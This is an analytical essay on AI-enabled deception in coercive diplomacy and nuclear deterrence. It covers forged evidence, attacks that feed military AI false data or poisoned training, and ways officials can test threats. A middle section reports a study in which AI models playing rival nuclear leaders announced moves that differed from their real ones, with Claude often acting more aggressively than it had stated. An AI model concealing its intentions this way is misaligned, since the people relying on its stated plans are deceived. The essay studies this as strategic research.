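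The best moment to deceive people with publicly circulated fake pictures and video has probably passed, because journalists and officials around the world learned from the war with Iran to expect fakes. The danger is greater with evidence that intelligence analysts still think is hard to forge, such as weeks of consistent radio traffic or readings from a network of sensors.

Even an aware target does worse than when forgery was hard, because it now resists the 18 strong coercers too. It suffers the full loss each time, whereas it would once have believed their pictures, given in and lost only 40.

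### Reasons to expect a larger effect

The example has one picture, but a forger could produce many kinds of evidence that agree with each other. Suppose the target receives a satellite picture, an intercepted message and an informant's report, each twice as likely to appear if the coercer is strong than if it is weak. If the three are independent, the target's belief that the coercer is strong should rise from 0.2 to 0.67. If one forger made all three, they count as one piece of evidence, and the belief should rise only to 0.33. The target yields in the first case and resists in the second, so the outcome depends on whether it notices that the reports have a common author. Garbo exploited the same mistake with his imaginary sub-agents, but people had to write every word those agents sent. Software could give each false source its own style, contacts and history.

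A deceiver could also target the other side's computers. Armed forces increasingly use AI to sort pictures and signals and summarise them for commanders. If the software were fed false data, it could count a division that does not exist and report the number without any sign of doubt, and officers might trust it because it came from their own system. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, considers how attacks that disrupt, deny or manipulate military AI could affect credibility, escalation and trust. It notes that research on AI and strategic stability has mostly covered systems that work. An older RAND paper on AI and nuclear war reported that many experts feared an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs.

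It is uncertain how easy this would be. A report by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. The consequences would be larger, though, once NATO depended on such systems to see, decide and act under pressure. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) found that many of the attacks it studied for hiding objects from military software were infeasible, because the attacker would need to know too much about the system and would have no practical way to deliver the attack. Planting a false object differs from hiding a real one, and the software has changed since 2022, so this finding offers only indirect reassurance.

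Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) contains the most developed argument that AI favours deception. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of the book, gives two reasons why Geist doubts that computers can lift the fog of war. First, some of the data may be disinformation or come from a faulty sensor. To decide which data to ignore, analysts need a theory of what is reliable, and they cannot get that theory from the same doubtful data. Second, although more data rules out some false pictures of the battlefield, the computation needed to fit all the data together can grow faster than any computer can keep up with.

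Lin adds that this second result holds for the worst cases, and that approximate answers may be good enough in ordinary ones. He puts more weight on the practical point that the hiding side knows its own forces and can test its countermeasures against simulated attacks, while the searching side has to guess what it will meet. Geist's "fog-of-war machines," as Karadeniz (2025) describes them in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, combine deepfakes with false radio signals and radar deception. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, such systems might help nuclear deterrence hold, because no attacker could be confident of finding all of an opponent's missiles.

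This argument is about hiding real forces, and only part of it applies to inventing forces that do not exist. A forger can also test its work in advance, for example by running a fake image through the commercial detectors that investigators use. A decoy that protects a real launcher also adds a false one to the opponent's count. But hiding is easier, because an attacker who wants to disarm a nuclear power must find nearly every missile, while a target that suspects a bluff may need only one good look at a base to see that it is empty when it should be full.

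AI that speeds up a crisis may help a weak state bluff, because the enemy's leader has less time to discover a forgery. But it may also make him more likely to attack, which is the worst outcome for the bluffing state. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that military AI may leave leaders less time to decide, and that recommendations they cannot examine may push them towards acting. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, fears that AI advice will make leaders overconfident in a nuclear crisis, for instance by persuading them that an enemy's forces are more vulnerable to a first strike than they are. A leader whose software inclines him to act may attack the invented force instead of yielding to it. A senior American special operations officer made a similar point in August, according to Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations,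 raises chances of large conflict*.

### Simulated nuclear crises between AI models

AI could plan a deception as well as produce the evidence for it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, behave as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced a move of their own, and separately chose a real one from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The announced move did not have to match the real one. Twelve of the games had a deadline. The program also turned some nuclear moves into more extreme ones at random, and only the side that had made the move knew this was an accident.

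The announced and real moves matched about 70 per cent of the time, but only 50 per cent for Gemini. Claude's moves mostly matched at low levels of escalation, but 70 per cent of its mid-level moves and 60 per cent of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced. At those levels it almost never threatened more than it carried out. Most of this deception was therefore the opposite of a bluff, and closer to the way Slantchev's strong states feign weakness. Claude's opponents failed to adapt, although they could see the record of earlier turns.

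GPT-5.2 bluffed by announcing nuclear moves and then making milder ones. During one game, Claude wrote in its notes that its opponent's credibility was "shattered" after two empty nuclear threats. In a game with a deadline, GPT-5.2's reputation for bluffing became useful. It announced a nuclear move but made a conventional one, and Gemini predicted another conventional move on the next turn. Instead, GPT-5.2 announced and chose a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

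Threats rarely worked, whether true or false. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level moves, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Payne's results are reasonable evidence that these models can conceal their intentions and track an opponent's reputation over many turns. But the design invited deception by asking separately for an announcement and a real move, and one of the two leaders was described as cunning and unpredictable, so some of the deception may come from the role.

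These games do not show that governments can be fooled. The models could lie only about their intentions. They could not fake missiles or pictures, and their opponents had no satellites, agents or telephone with which to check their claims. A model also loses nothing when its simulated cities are destroyed, which may partly explain why none of them ever conceded anything, whereas Hácha and the Guatemalan colonels did. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding. The companies have since released several newer models.

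### How an official can test a threat

A target with its own sensors can undo most of a forgery's effect. In the earlier example, the unaware target sees the picture and believes with probability 0.69 that the coercer is strong. It then sends a reconnaissance aircraft that would find real launchers nine times out of ten, and the aircraft finds nothing. The target's belief falls to 0.18 and it resists. Its belief would fall below the threshold even if the aircraft would find real launchers only a little more than seven times in ten. This works only if the forger has not also tampered with the aircraft's data, which is why the attacks on military AI matter.

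An official without aircraft to check for a claimed force can still ask the foreign power said to be behind it. The Guatemalan officers called the American ambassador to their meeting, and a bluffer with no real patron could not have passed that test. AI can imitate an ambassador's voice in a call that the forger makes. It is much harder to intercept a call that the officer makes himself, to a number he has used for years, and harder still to send a false ambassador to his house.

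The officer can also demand a physical show of force. The CIA's contact in Guatemala asked for aircraft over the capital, and the CIA sent them. Demanding a particular aircraft over a particular building at noon on Thursday is a very good test, because video cannot satisfy it. In Jervis's terms, the officer chooses the index himself, and the forger has no time to prepare one. But officials who want an excuse to give way will not ask for proof, and subverters tend to look for such officials.

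AI might be able to persuade such officials. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers. The study measured the effect on individuals, and nobody has tested AI persuasion on a general staff, which has rival branches, records and people whose job is to doubt. But conspirators work on people one at a time. A colonel deciding whether to abandon his president cares most about what the other colonels will do, so false messages from them might influence him more than faked evidence of an army on the border. He could check the messages by asking the other colonels in person, but during a coup he might be afraid to.

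General distrust is of limited help to a subverter because it makes real force more valuable. Officers who expect forgeries discount true threats along with false ones, so a foreign power with a real army has to do something expensive, such as moving its troops, to get the attention that it could once get with a photograph.

States with strong armies make the most believable threats, and they have no need to fake military strength. They may lack the will to use it, as the United States may have in Guatemala. A forged marching order, or a fake recording of a president ordering his generals to attack, would misrepresent only that will, which satellites cannot photograph. The target government could still call the embassy to check, but the embassy might be glad to neither confirm nor deny the order.
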